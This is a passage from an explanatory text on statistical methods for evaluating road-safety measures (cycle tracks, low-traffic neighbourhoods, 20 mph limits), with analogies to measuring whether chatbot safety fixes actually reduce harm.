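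Collision counts and collision rates per cyclist can give very different results. *Cyclist-motor vehicle collisions before and after implementation of cycle tracks in Toronto* (Ling, Rothman and colleagues, 2020) covers six tracks, totalling 8.8 km, that the city built in 2013 and 2014. In the two years after each track opened, collisions between cyclists and motor vehicles on those streets were 2.06 times as frequent as in the two years before (1.51 to 2.81). But there were 2.57 times as many cyclists, and after adjusting for this and for the season, the researchers found a 38% fall in the collision rate per cyclist (rate ratio 0.62, 0.44 to 0.89). Dividing 2.06 by 2.57 gives 0.80, so the size of the reported benefit depends on the statistical model as well as the counts.

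Both Toronto figures are useful. Someone deciding whether to ride to work needs the risk per cyclist, while a hospital needs to know how many injured people to expect. If a study reports only one figure, people who need the other may draw the wrong conclusion.

### When cyclists change streets

Cycling fell by 42% on the other roads in Harland's towns, probably because many cyclists had moved to the new routes. Researchers call this diversion, and it means the measure has changed the control area too.

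Wheeler's 1987 study examined two cycle schemes at entrances to Hyde Park in London. After the scheme at Albert Gate opened, the number of cyclists there rose by 59%, while at two nearby counting points it fell by 21% and 12%. At Albion Gate the number rose by only 2%, but at the three nearest gates it fell by 63%, 62% and 44%. Within 18 months, public transport fares in London fell by 32%, rose by 96% and then fell by 25%, which must have affected how many people cycled. Wheeler used counts at control sites to allow for such general changes, and estimated that Albion Gate had 47% more cyclists than it would have had without the scheme.

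A simple case shows what diversion does to the rate ratio. Two streets each have 1,000 cyclists a day and 20 collisions a year. One of them gets a cycle lane that makes no difference to anyone's risk, but 250 cyclists prefer it and switch streets. The treated street now has 25 collisions and the other has 15:

rate ratio = (25 ÷ 20) ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 1.67

The lane appears to increase collisions by two thirds, even though it has no effect on risk and the two streets together still have 40 collisions. Adjusting for the number of cyclists on each street brings the ratio back to 1, provided that the cyclists who switched streets are as careful as those who stayed.

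Researchers can also avoid the problem by drawing a boundary around both streets and comparing the whole area with a distant one. Cyclists who move between streets within the area do not change its total collisions. Wheeler counted collisions in an area of 12 km² around the route. They rose by 4%, although injury collisions fell by 30% at Albert Gate and did not change at Albion Gate. However, the total for such an area includes collisions on many streets that the measure could not affect, and these can hide a real local benefit.

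In Toronto, Ling and colleagues also looked at streets between 151 and 550 metres from the new tracks, where collisions per kilometre of street fell by 35% (24% to 46%). They call this a "safety halo", but the fall might equally mean that cyclists had left those streets. They had expected cyclists to change routes, and they measured cycle traffic only on the streets with tracks. A researcher who used the surrounding streets as the control area would calculate a rate ratio of 2.06 ÷ 0.65, or about 3.2, and conclude that the tracks were extremely dangerous.

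### London's low-traffic neighbourhoods

Some studies published since the Cochrane review have dealt with these problems much better than most of the studies it included. The best examples concern low-traffic neighbourhoods, where a council uses bollards, planters or cameras to stop motorists from driving through residential streets. Opponents argue that this only moves the traffic and the danger to the surrounding main roads, known as boundary roads.

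Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues (2025), in *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, examined all 113 schemes that London councils introduced between 2015 and 2024. They counted police-recorded injuries on each stretch of road in every quarter from January 2012 to June 2024. This let them compare each stretch with its own past while allowing for the citywide trend. They analysed the boundary roads separately instead of using them as controls.

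| Where | Change in injuries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the neighbourhoods, all injuries | −35% | −40% to −29% |
| Inside the neighbourhoods, deaths and serious injuries | −37% | −48% to −24% |
| Boundary roads, all injuries | −2% | −5% to +2% |
| Boundary roads, deaths and serious injuries | 0% | −7% to +8% |

Councils later removed 27 of the schemes, and injuries went back up to their earlier level. This is unusually good evidence that the schemes reduced injuries, because any other cause would have had to appear when each scheme began and reverse when it ended, in different places and years.

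The results for boundary roads are reassuring but not conclusive. Main roads usually have far more injuries than side streets, so even a 2% increase, the upper limit of the interval, would cancel part of the gain inside the neighbourhoods. The estimates are also of the number of injuries, and some of the reduction must come from fewer cars on the streets. That is not a problem here, because the measure is meant to work by removing cars.

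The same team then tested whether injuries fall at the junction where a closed side street meets the main road, since fewer cars should turn there. *Removing Through-traffic on Minor Roads Reduces Road Danger at Junctions* (Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues, 2025) compared casualties at 790 such junctions before and after the closures, using 14,614 junctions elsewhere in London to allow for the general trend. Casualties fell by 14% (8% to 21%). At 1,566 other junctions on the boundary roads, where the side street stayed open, casualties changed by +0.6% (−5% to +7%).

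That second group of junctions makes the study convincing. A new crossing or better enforcement along a main road would probably have reduced casualties at both kinds of junction, but casualties fell only where the council had closed the side street. The effect on deaths and serious injuries alone, −10% (−23% to +5%), was less certain because there were fewer of them.

Kampakis (2026) questions the favourable findings in a working paper, *Evidence Over Ideology*. Kampakis analysed four of the London neighbourhoods and found a statistically significant reduction inside only one, after correcting for the possibility that councils had chosen places with unusually many recent collisions. But the data began in 2020, so the period before the scheme in London Fields, Hackney, lasted only five and a half months and contained eight collisions. The pandemic had also changed how people travelled during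 that period. Kampakis concedes that such a short period prevented a proper check for parallel trends, and that the results do not rule out that these schemes can reduce casualties.

The paper shows how much a researcher's choices can matter. Collisions also fell outside the London Fields neighbourhood, and this reduction was statistically significant when Kampakis used a surrounding band 500 metres wide, but not 250 metres or one kilometre.

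An earlier study by Goodman, Furlong and colleagues, *Impacts of 2020 low traffic neighbourhoods in London on road traffic injuries*, also had to account for the pandemic. It compared injuries in the last three months of 2020 with those in the same months of 2018 and 2019. Injuries inside the new neighbourhoods halved relative to the rest of London (ratio 0.51). After considering how travel had changed, the researchers were confident of a substantial fall in risk only for pedestrians. The later estimate of 35% is smaller and more believable because it draws on more than twelve years of records.

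### A staged release of the chatbot's new reply

The chatbot company from the earlier example could copy the London design by releasing its new reply to users in distress in some countries three months before the others. With the earlier figures, suicide attempts fall from 40 to 30 in the countries with the new reply and from 40 to 31 in the rest:

rate ratio = (30 ÷ 40) ÷ (31 ÷ 40) = 0.97

The reduction of 25% has shrunk to 3%, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.88.

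The number of conversations can take the place of cycle counts. If it rises from 10 million to 12 million in the countries with the new reply and stays at 10 million in the others, the company multiplies 0.97 by 10/12 and gets 0.81 (0.41 to 1.57). This adjustment is fair if the chatbot happened to gain new users in those countries, but not if the new reply brought the same people back more often. The company should publish the ratio with and without the adjustment, along with the number of users.

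The company could learn little from either figure, because the intervals are so wide. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction, it would need roughly 600 attempts in each of the four counts. A company with hundreds of millions of users might well have that many attempts, but it would need a way to count them.

The company would also have to choose the countries carefully. Suicide rates in many countries peak in spring, so Canada would be a poor control for Australia. A celebrity's death or a new national helpline could change the number of attempts in one country only. Comparing groups within a country avoids these problems. The company could give the new reply to paying subscribers first and keep the old one for everyone else. Both groups would experience the same season and news. They would differ in age and income, but that matters only if their rates would have changed differently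 without the new reply. Better still, the company could choose the groups at random, which would turn the staged release into a randomised trial.

Whatever groups it chooses, the company needs records from several periods before the change, and it must make any other changes to the chatbot in all groups. It should also be wary of using countries that switched early as controls for those that switch later. If the benefit of the new reply grows over several months, the early countries will still be improving, and the reply will look less effective than it is in the later ones.

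### Why AI measures seldom leave a control group

London's councils introduced 113 schemes over nine years and left most of the city's streets unchanged. AI developers rarely introduce changes this gradually. A company usually serves all its users from a small number of models and can add a filter for everyone on the same day. By the time an outside researcher hears of the change, no one may still be using the old version as a comparison.

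Using another company's chatbot as the control can understate a safeguard's benefit, because competitors adopt each other's safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, almost all leading models now undergo adversarial training. If a safeguard cuts harm by 30% at the company that introduces it, and a partial copy cuts harm by 15% at the control company, the rate ratio will be 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or 0.82. The study would then show an 18% reduction in harm instead of 30%.

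A cycle lane tends to look worse than it is because it attracts activity to the treated street, but diversion between AI companies would tend to make a safety measure look better than it is. Suppose two chatbots each help with 100 frauds a month. One company introduces a strict filter, and the people behind 30 of those frauds switch to the other chatbot. The counts become 70 and 130, and the rate ratio is 0.54. The filter appears to have prevented almost half of the frauds, but the total is still 200 a month. Researchers would need to count harm across all the chatbots that a fraudster might use, much as Wheeler counted collisions around the whole park.

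Developers also change several things at once. A new version of a chatbot may come with different training data, a new filter, more capabilities and a lower price, all of which could affect who uses it and what goes wrong. Even with a perfect control group, a comparison would measure only their combined effect. The Hyde Park schemes Wheeler studied posed the same difficulty because they included both new crossings and separate paths, but a council can build a crossing somewhere else without the path. Outsiders cannot test the changes to an AI model separately unless the developer helps them.

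Comparing states would probably not reveal the effect of a state law on AI safety, even though a state border divides people who are otherwise similar. A developer that changes its procedures to comply with California's SB 53 will probably apply them to its customers in Texas as well, because running two versions of a product is expensive. A researcher who compared the two states would then find a rate ratio close to 1 even if the law had prevented a great deal of harm. Developers too small for a law to cover could serve as a comparison, but their products and users are likely to be very different.

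Better control groups are occasionally available. Companies sometimes launch a feature in one country months before another, and business customers may stay on an old model after the public has moved to a new one. Researchers can easily miss these opportunities, because they need the developer's records from before the change and often have to ask for them before anyone knows the comparison will be interesting.

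### A re-audit of face analysis and the Autopilot recall

Published controlled before-after studies that count real harm from AI systems are rare. Two cases come fairly close, but each lacks part of the design.

The older one concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that they made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test after the companies had updated their products. Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming companies leads them to improve, so they also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

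| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, have no "before" figures, so nobody can calculate a rate ratio. They may have been improving too, from an even worse start. But to have halved its error rate as IBM did, Amazon would have had to start at about 64%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Kairos would have had to start at 46%. The companies named in the first audit therefore probably improved more than these two.

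That doesn't establish the cause, because the three companies may already have been planning their updates, and they knew which kinds of photograph the auditors would use. The outcome was also the error rate in a test, which is only an indirect measure of harm such as a wrongful arrest.

The second case involves real crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It soon put the number of those crashes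 at 20.

To estimate the update's effect from the twenty crashes that followed it, the regulator would also need the number of crashes before the update, the distance people drove with Autopilot on in both periods, and a comparable group of cars without the update. Tesla could supply the earlier crash count and the distances. But there was hardly any comparable group, because the company had updated almost the whole fleet within a short time, and the cars that missed the update were probably ones their owners seldom drove. Other manufacturers' cars could serve as a control group, but their systems work differently and attract different drivers.

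The regulator could find fault with the remedy without a rate ratio. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse it, which is a weakness regardless of the crash figures. To measure the effect as well, it could have asked Tesla to update half of the cars a few months before the rest, but that would have left about a million drivers with controls that the regulator already considered inadequate.

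## Regression to the mean in roads and in AI tests

Councils often rebuild a junction because it has just had a bad year. Suppose a junction averages six collisions a year over the long run but has ten this year. If nothing about the junction has changed, the best forecast for next year is still six. A council that repaints the road markings after the bad year will probably see about four fewer collisions and credit the paint. Regression to the mean is this tendency for an unusually bad record to be followed by a more ordinary one, even without any intervention.

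The Highway Safety Manual's *Fundamentals* (2009), a chapter for American traffic engineers, also uses the name "selection bias" for the error caused by regression to the mean. The error affects spending too, since a junction that had an unlucky run of crashes may get the new design before a more dangerous one does.

The effect can be very large. On 20,762 one-kilometre sections of highway in Ontario, the average number of accidents per section rose from 0.71 in one year to 0.75 in the next. Yet the 791 sections with exactly three accidents in the first year averaged 1.84 in the second, a fall of 39%. The 12,859 sections with no accidents in the first year averaged 0.40 in the second.

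A longer record reduces regression to the mean, because good and bad years partly cancel out. On rural roads in Israel, sections with at least one accident in a single year had 40% fewer accidents the next year. Sections that had averaged at least one a year for six years still had 14% fewer in the seventh. But traffic and road conditions change over six years, so old accidents may be a poor guide to present risk.

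### Why an ordinary control area does not help

Suppose collisions at a treated junction fall from 10 to 7, while ordinary junctions nearby average 4 in both years. The rate ratio is 0.70. Comparison with the nearby junctions removes any general trend, but it cannot remove regression to the mean, because those junctions did not have an unusually bad year.

Researchers could instead look for untreated junctions that also had 10 collisions. If collisions at these junctions fall to 8 without any treatment, the rate ratio is (7 ÷ 10) ÷ (8 ÷ 10), or 0.875, so most of the apparent benefit disappears.

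The junctions being compared must also be of the same kind. Ten collisions may be normal at a busy crossroads but unusually high at a quiet one. If a council installs an ineffective measure at the busy crossroads, the count there will stay near 10 while the count at the quiet one falls to 8. The measure then appears to increase collisions by 25%.

Another approach is to check whether the period before the measure was unusual. In *Bicycle Tracks and Lanes*, Søren Underlien Jensen examined long-term crash trends in Copenhagen and found no significantly abnormal counts before the city built its cycle tracks. Jensen estimated that the tracks increased crashes and injuries by about 10%. A return to normal after bad years would have lowered these numbers, so it cannot explain the increase.

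### The empirical Bayes correction

Researchers can also estimate how many collisions a site would have had without the measure, using a method called empirical Bayes. It combines the site's own record with the average at similar sites:

expected collisions = *w* × *μ* + (1 − *w*) × the site's own count

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *μ*/*φ*)

*μ* is the average count at similar sites over the same length of time, and *φ* measures how alike those sites are. Even if every site had the same underlying risk, their counts would vary by chance, with a variance of about *μ*. Real differences in risk add a variance of *μ*²/*φ*. The weight *w* is the share of the total variance that comes from chance. When the sites are very alike, *φ* is large, *w* is close to 1, and the site's own record has almost no effect on the estimate.

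Suppose that similar junctions average 4 collisions a year, that *φ* is 2, and that the treated junction had 10 collisions in the year before and 7 in the year after:

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + 4/2) = 1/3

expected collisions = 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 10 = 8

The apparent fall from 10 to 7 was 30%, but the fall from the expected 8 was 12.5%. Even this smaller figure is very uncertain, because the interval around the ratio of 7 to 8 (0.875) runs from roughly 0.34 to 2.2.

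If the junction had instead recorded 30 collisions over three years, *μ* would be 12 for the whole period and *w* would fall to 1/7. The expected number would be 9.1 a year, because three bad years in a row are less likely than one to be due to chance.

The correction assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods, so researchers still need a control area to measure the general trend. *Road Safety Performance Associated with Improved Traffic Signal Design* uses empirical Bayes to correct for regression to the mean and a comparison group to account for the trend, and stresses that this group should be a random sample. If collisions at ordinary junctions rose by 10%, the 8 collisions expected in the example would become 8.8.

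English researchers introduced the empirical Bayes method to road safety in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021). Hauer, Harwood and colleagues gave two reasons for using it in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*. It removes the bias that arises when the reason for studying a site is connected with its accident record, and it makes estimates more precise when researchers have only two or three years of data.

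The Ontario records allow a simple test of the idea. If accidents at each site follow a Poisson distribution, the first year's counts are enough to predict the second year's, without *φ*. The expected second-year total on sections that had three accidents in the first year is four times the number of sections that had four. There were 374 sections with four, which gives a prediction of 1,496 accidents. The actual total was 1,456. Assuming that each section would repeat its first year gives 2,373.

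The same rule worked fairly well on a real safety measure. Simple before-after comparisons suggested that yellow bars painted across the road at approaches to British roundabouts had reduced accidents by 64% to 76%, depending on which sites the researchers included. The correction lowered the range to between 52% and 63%. A study with proper control sites found a 57% reduction.

### Choosing the similar sites

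The method depends heavily on which sites researchers count as similar. In *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"*, Hauer pointed out that researchers need a very large reference group of these sites, that their choice of group is partly arbitrary, and that its members usually differ from the treated site in some way.

| Average at the reference sites (*μ*), with *φ* = 2 | Expected collisions at the treated junction | Apparent effect if 7 occur |
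|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 17% increase |
| 4 | 8.0 | 12.5% decrease |
| 9 | 9.8 | 29% decrease |

A researcher who wanted a favourable result could get one by choosing busier junctions for the reference group. Hauer's remedy was to fit a statistical model that predicts the average from features such as traffic volume and road layout. This makes the choice of reference group less arbitrary, but someone must first collect the data and build the model.

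Empirical Bayes is often impossible to use for bicycles. The National Academies' *Safety Evaluation of On-Street Bicycle Facility Design Features* (2025) could not use it in a before-after study of separated cycle lanes in the United States, because it had no relevant models of expected crashes. The lanes it studied in Seattle averaged only 0.083 crashes before installation and 0.089 afterwards. With an average that low and a *φ* of 2, *w* would be 0.96, so nearly all of the estimate would have to come from the missing model.

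### Raised cycle crossings in Gothenburg

Correcting for regression to the mean reversed the result of a Swedish study in the Cochrane review. Gothenburg had raised and coloured the crossings where cyclists on its main routes cross minor roads at junctions. Mulvaney and colleagues report that Gårder, Leden and colleagues compared collisions at treated and untreated junctions, using an index that works like the rate ratio. The index for collisions between cyclists and motor vehicles was 0.81, which suggests a fall of 19%.

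The Swedish researchers suspected bias in the choice of junctions. When they allowed for regression to the mean, the index rose to 1.08, an increase of 8%. The standard deviation, a measure of the index's uncertainty, fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Hauer and colleagues expect this gain in precision from the method.

However, cycling had increased 75% to 100% on the rebuilt sections, compared with about 20% on the control sections. The researchers concluded that the new layout had probably increased cycling by at least 50%. Dividing 1.08 by 1.5 gives 0.72, and they judged that the most likely effect was a 30% lower risk for each cyclist.

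This inference is reasonable but not secure. Even if the estimate of 50% more cycling were exact, the ratio per cyclist could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 1.01, allowing two standard deviations either side of 1.08. And if risk per cyclist falls as cycling increases, as Jacobsen found, 50% more cycling would by itself produce only about 18% more collisions, and the crossings would then have reduced the risk by about 8%.

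The two corrections change the estimate in opposite directions, each by about a third. Adjusting only for the growth in cycling would have given a 46% reduction in risk. Mulvaney and colleagues note that some of the other studies in their review did not consider regression to the mean.

### Fifty failed prompts

AI developers can make the same mistake. They test a chatbot by sending it requests that it should refuse. When it gives a harmful answer, they try to fix the problem and then resend the requests it failed on.

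Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer every time it is sent. About 50 fail on the first run. The developer adjusts the model, sends those 50 again, and finds that only two or three fail. The result would have been the same without the adjustment, because 5% of 50 is 2.5, but it looks like a 95% reduction. A new run of all 1,000 prompts would again produce about 50 failures, nearly all from prompts that had passed the first time.

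Real prompts differ in how often they fail. If 20 of the 1,000 always fail and the other 980 fail 3% of the time, the first run will produce about 49 failures, and about 21 of those prompts will fail again when rerun. The false improvement is then 58% instead of 95%. The more prompts differ, the stronger the evidence from a single failure that a prompt is prone to failing, just as a bad year is stronger evidence that a junction is dangerous when junctions differ greatly in risk.

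Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much answers change from run to run. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four levels of temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5% at the lowest temperature to 24% at the highest.

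Some of this variation came from the judge. At the lowest temperature, one model gave exactly the same answer five times to 154 of the prompts, but the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. A developer could therefore see a failed prompt pass on the second run even though the answer had not changed.

Stability also varied by subject. Verdicts on requests for copyrighted text were very unstable, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm met Larsen's definition of unstable. Many failures were persistent, with half of the prompts that ever produced full compliance doing so in about half of the runs or more. Retesting failures from this set would give a false improvement much smaller than 95%, but still misleading. All four models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

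### Picking the best version, or acting after a scandal

Regression to the mean can also make a new version of a model look safer than it is. Suppose that a developer trains 20 versions, all with a 5% failure rate, tests each on 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. By luck alone, that version will have about 37 failures instead of the expected 50. The developer might announce a 26% improvement, but that version will probably fail about 50 times in the next test of the same size. A fair estimate requires a test that wasn't used to choose the version.

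Companies also change their chatbots after public incidents. In a hypothetical case, a company gets four complaints a month about dangerous replies from a typical country. One country sends ten in a month, a newspaper reports on them, and the company changes the chatbot there. The next month, the company gets seven complaints from that country. If complaint rates vary between countries as much as collisions did between the junctions in the earlier example, the company should have expected eight even without the change.

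News coverage makes complaint counts harder to interpret, because readers may look for replies like the ones reported and complain about them, then lose interest a few weeks later. Empirical Bayes does not correct for this. It also requires a reference group, and a company whose whole service had a bad month may have no comparable service to use.

### Testing whether a fix works

A developer can avoid most of these errors by rerunning the failed prompts before trying a fix. Of the 50 failed prompts, only two or three would fail again. The developer then uses the first run only to choose the prompts and takes the "before" figure from the second.

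One extra run gives a rough figure, so it is better to send each prompt many times. Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common verdict from 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and that ten runs raised this to 97.8%. But if only the most common verdict is counted, a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in twenty would still count as refused, so developers should record how often each prompt fails.

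Repeating the same prompts doesn't show how the model handles others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the variation between answers to one question from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the variation between answers. Prompts that the developer did not use to find or fix the problem also show whether the model has merely learned to refuse the 50 prompts it failed on.

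The most useful safeguard is to run the old model alongside the new one. Both should get the same prompts, at the same temperature and with the same judge. Comparing them prompt by prompt also removes much of the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. In the constructed case, the expected results would be:

| Test | Old model | New model, useless fix | New model, fix that halves the risk |
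|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 failures, sent again once to the new model only | 50 of 50, from the first run | 2 or 3 of 50 | 1 or 2 of 50 |
| The same 50 prompts, sent 20 times to both models | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 25 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 fresh prompts, sent once to both models | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 25 of 1,000 |

The retest of the new model alone makes both fixes look like triumphs. Either of the other tests would probably tell them apart.

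*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind in its study of whether small language models can correct their answers with the help of a generated hint. In a separate test, the researchers left out the hint, told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 2.45%, so asking again could explain little of any larger gain from the hints. Even this comparison gave the models some help, because telling a model that it got a yes-or-no question wrong gives away the answer. To test a safety fix, a developer should resend exactly the same prompt to the old model with no comment.

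A developer can keep an old model and test it again at any time, whereas a city cannot collect more data on a junction's old layout after rebuilding it. Outside auditors often lose access to the old model when the company withdraws it. They would need to run their prompts repeatedly while it is still available, before they know which failures the company will decide to fix.

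## Time series and comparisons without a before period

A measure that reaches every street or every user on the same day leaves no control group, but researchers can still compare a long series of counts from before and after the change. If nobody recorded when the measure began, they can only compare places that have it with places that don't.

### Level and trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers usually fit a regression with four coefficients:

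collisions in a month = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the start

"Month" counts from the start of the record, and "after" is 0 before the measure starts and 1 from then on. β₀ is the level at the start of the record, β₁ the trend before the measure, β₂ the sudden change in level when the measure starts, and β₃ the change in trend afterwards. *Evaluation of a quality improvement intervention for obstetric and neonatal care*, a study of health facilities in India, used an equation of this form.

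Suppose a city starts with 100 collisions a month and the number falls by 0.5 every month. After two years the city lowers its speed limits. The old trend predicts 88 collisions in the next month, but there are 80, so β₂ is −8. From then on the number falls by 1 a month instead of 0.5, so β₃ is −0.5. The monthly average for the first year under the new limits is about 20 lower than for the two years before. The old trend would have produced 9 of those 20, so the measure accounts for only 11.

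Researchers have to decide what kind of change to look for. A road hump should work at once, while a training course for drivers may take years. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, say it is essential to decide this in advance and that researchers often don't. Researchers who decide after seeing the data can try a step, a change in slope and a delayed step, and report whichever looks best. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also warn about autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Thirty-six similar months contain less information than 36 independent ones, so a regression that ignores autocorrelation usually gives too narrow a confidence interval.

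A control series helps when another event in the same month affects both series. If collisions on unchanged roads drop by 3 a month when the new limits start, the estimated effect shrinks from −8 to −5. The model in *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of child psychiatry in Stockholm, makes this adjustment by including a separate level, trend and changes for the control series. It also includes a term for exposure, such as patient-days. *Are We in Control?* describes the control series as a real-world counterfactual, whereas with a single series the counterfactual has to be projected from its own past trend.

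### London's 20 mph zones

*Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London, 1986-2006* (Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues, 2009) is the only interrupted time series that Mulvaney and colleagues included. It used 21 years of police records for 119,029 stretches of road, compared each stretch with its own past and allowed for the general fall in casualties across London. The zones opened in different years, so no single event could explain a fall in casualties in all of them.

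| Casualties | Fall inside the zones | Fall on adjacent roads |
|---|---|---|
| All road users | 41.9% (36.0 to 47.8) | 8.0% (4.4 to 11.5) |
| Cyclists | 16.9% (4.8 to 29.0) | 4.6% (−2.5 to 11.7) |

Casualties on neighbouring roads fell too, so the zones evidently did not push casualties onto them. For all road users, the difference between the zones and the adjacent roads is far too large to be due to chance. For cyclists, the difference is 12.3 percentage points, with an interval of about −2 to 26 if the two estimates are independent. The zones probably helped cyclists, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline figure of 42% suggests. Growth in cycling, which the researchers did not measure, may have hidden part of the benefit.

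London's zones had road humps and other obstacles that force drivers to slow down. Belfast used signs instead, and average speeds changed by less than 1 mph. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* found 3% fewer collisions in Belfast after one year and 15% fewer after three, with no statistically significant difference from the control sites. "20 mph" therefore covers at least two measures, and evidence that humps work does not show that signs do.

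### Wales lowers its default limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30 to 20 mph. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Statisticians have to count collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads together, because otherwise the change in limits alone would make collisions appear to rise sharply on 20 mph roads and fall sharply on 30 mph roads.

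Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, reports 299 collisions on these roads between April and June 2026, down from 477 in the same months of 2023. That is a fall of 37%, with an interval of 28% to 46% that accounts only for chance. Casualties fell from 584 to 378. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* calls these the lowest figures on record outside the pandemic.

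But collisions on these roads were already declining. If the earlier trend was 3% a year, it would account for a 9% fall over three years, leaving a reduction of about 31% attributable to the new limit. A single quarter can also be misleading. According to the Welsh Government's annual figures, there were 1,886 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2022, 1,445 in 2024 and 1,469 in 2025. Collisions appear to have dropped and then levelled off, and the spring of 2026 may turn out to have had unusually few.

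Other roads can serve as a control series. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compared running averages for the second quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024:

| Change in collisions | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

Only the Welsh roads covered by the policy show a large fall in casualties, but by spring 2026 casualties had almost certainly fallen on other Welsh roads too. Lee Waters, the minister who introduced the limit, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on those other roads, which "nullifies" the idea that they were falling anyway. His claim about the other roads was true up to the end of 2024. In spring 2026, however, total casualties on Welsh roads were 25% lower than in spring 2023. If casualties had not changed on the other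 roads, the 20 and 30 mph roads would need to have had about 71% of all casualties in 2023, but in 2022 they had only 57% of collisions.

The evidence still favours the policy after this correction. Between 2022 and 2025, collisions on the other roads rose by roughly 8%, while those on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 22%. The rate ratio is about 0.72 (0.65 to 0.79). This would overstate the policy's benefit if drivers had moved from the slower roads to faster ones, and Wales has no official traffic figures by speed limit to check this. In a reply from May 2026, the Welsh Government (2026) wrote that the independent evaluator would assess the available traffic data once the second stage of the evaluation began in October. The final report is due in 2029.

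A change in record-keeping complicates the figures for serious injuries. In May 2023, four months before the new limit, Dyfed-Powys Police began to record severity from a list of injuries instead of relying on officers' judgement. Police forces that make this change record more injuries as serious. Before adjusting for this, deaths and serious injuries rose by 21.2% on Welsh roads with higher limits and fell by 11.0% on 20 and 30 mph roads. After adjustment, the rise is 7.4% and the fall is 17.4%. South Wales Police changed systems in November 2025, and *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (Peters, 2026) reports that statisticians have queried the force's injury records.

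### Comparing streets at one moment

Many American cities do not record when they installed a bike lane. Researchers therefore often use a cross-sectional comparison, which compares streets with and without lanes over the same period. This method needs no data from before the lanes were installed, but the two groups of streets may already have differed then.

The National Academies tried to solve this with propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a street would get a lane, given its characteristics:

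probability = eˢ ÷ (1 + eˢ)

Here *s* is a weighted sum of characteristics such as width, speed limit and nearby land use, with weights chosen to predict which streets have lanes. Suppose two streets each have a score of 0.3, but only one has a lane. Across many such pairs, the streets with and without lanes should have similar widths, speed limits and surroundings. The researchers compare this to random selection. However, Seattle's score did not include the number of cyclists or earlier crashes, either of which could have influenced where the city built lanes.

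The researchers started with 99 stretches of street in Seattle that had a separated lane and 4,085 that had no bike lane. After matching, they had 111 with a separated lane and 147 without a bike lane. The number with a separated lane grew because the same stretch could appear more than once, which adds no new information about crashes.

### Seattle's 98%

The matched comparison found 98% fewer collisions on streets with separated lanes. But at the lanes Seattle installed in 2018 and 2019, average collisions rose 6%, from 0.0833 to 0.0885. Both results could be correct, since the streets were different. But if the Seattle lanes installed in those years had also cut the risk per cyclist by 98%, the number of cyclists would have had to increase more than fiftyfold to produce the 6% rise.

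The printed result for total collisions is also inconsistent. The estimate on the logarithmic scale is −4.115, its standard error is 3.238, and the p-value is given as below 0.01. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the lanes had no effect. It follows from dividing the estimate by the standard error:

−4.115 ÷ 3.238 = −1.27

A value of −1.27 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.00003 to 9.3, so the data would be compatible with almost no collisions or with nine times as many. Either the standard error or the p-value must be wrong, and the chapter repeats both in its summary. For its before-after model, which has a similar estimate and standard error (−5.017 and 4.546), the chapter correctly reports a p-value of 0.27.

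For crashes that caused injury or death, the printed numbers do agree with each other. The estimate is −6.583, the standard error is 3.170 and the p-value is just under 0.04. The interval for the ratio runs from almost zero to 0.69. This is some evidence of a reduction, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

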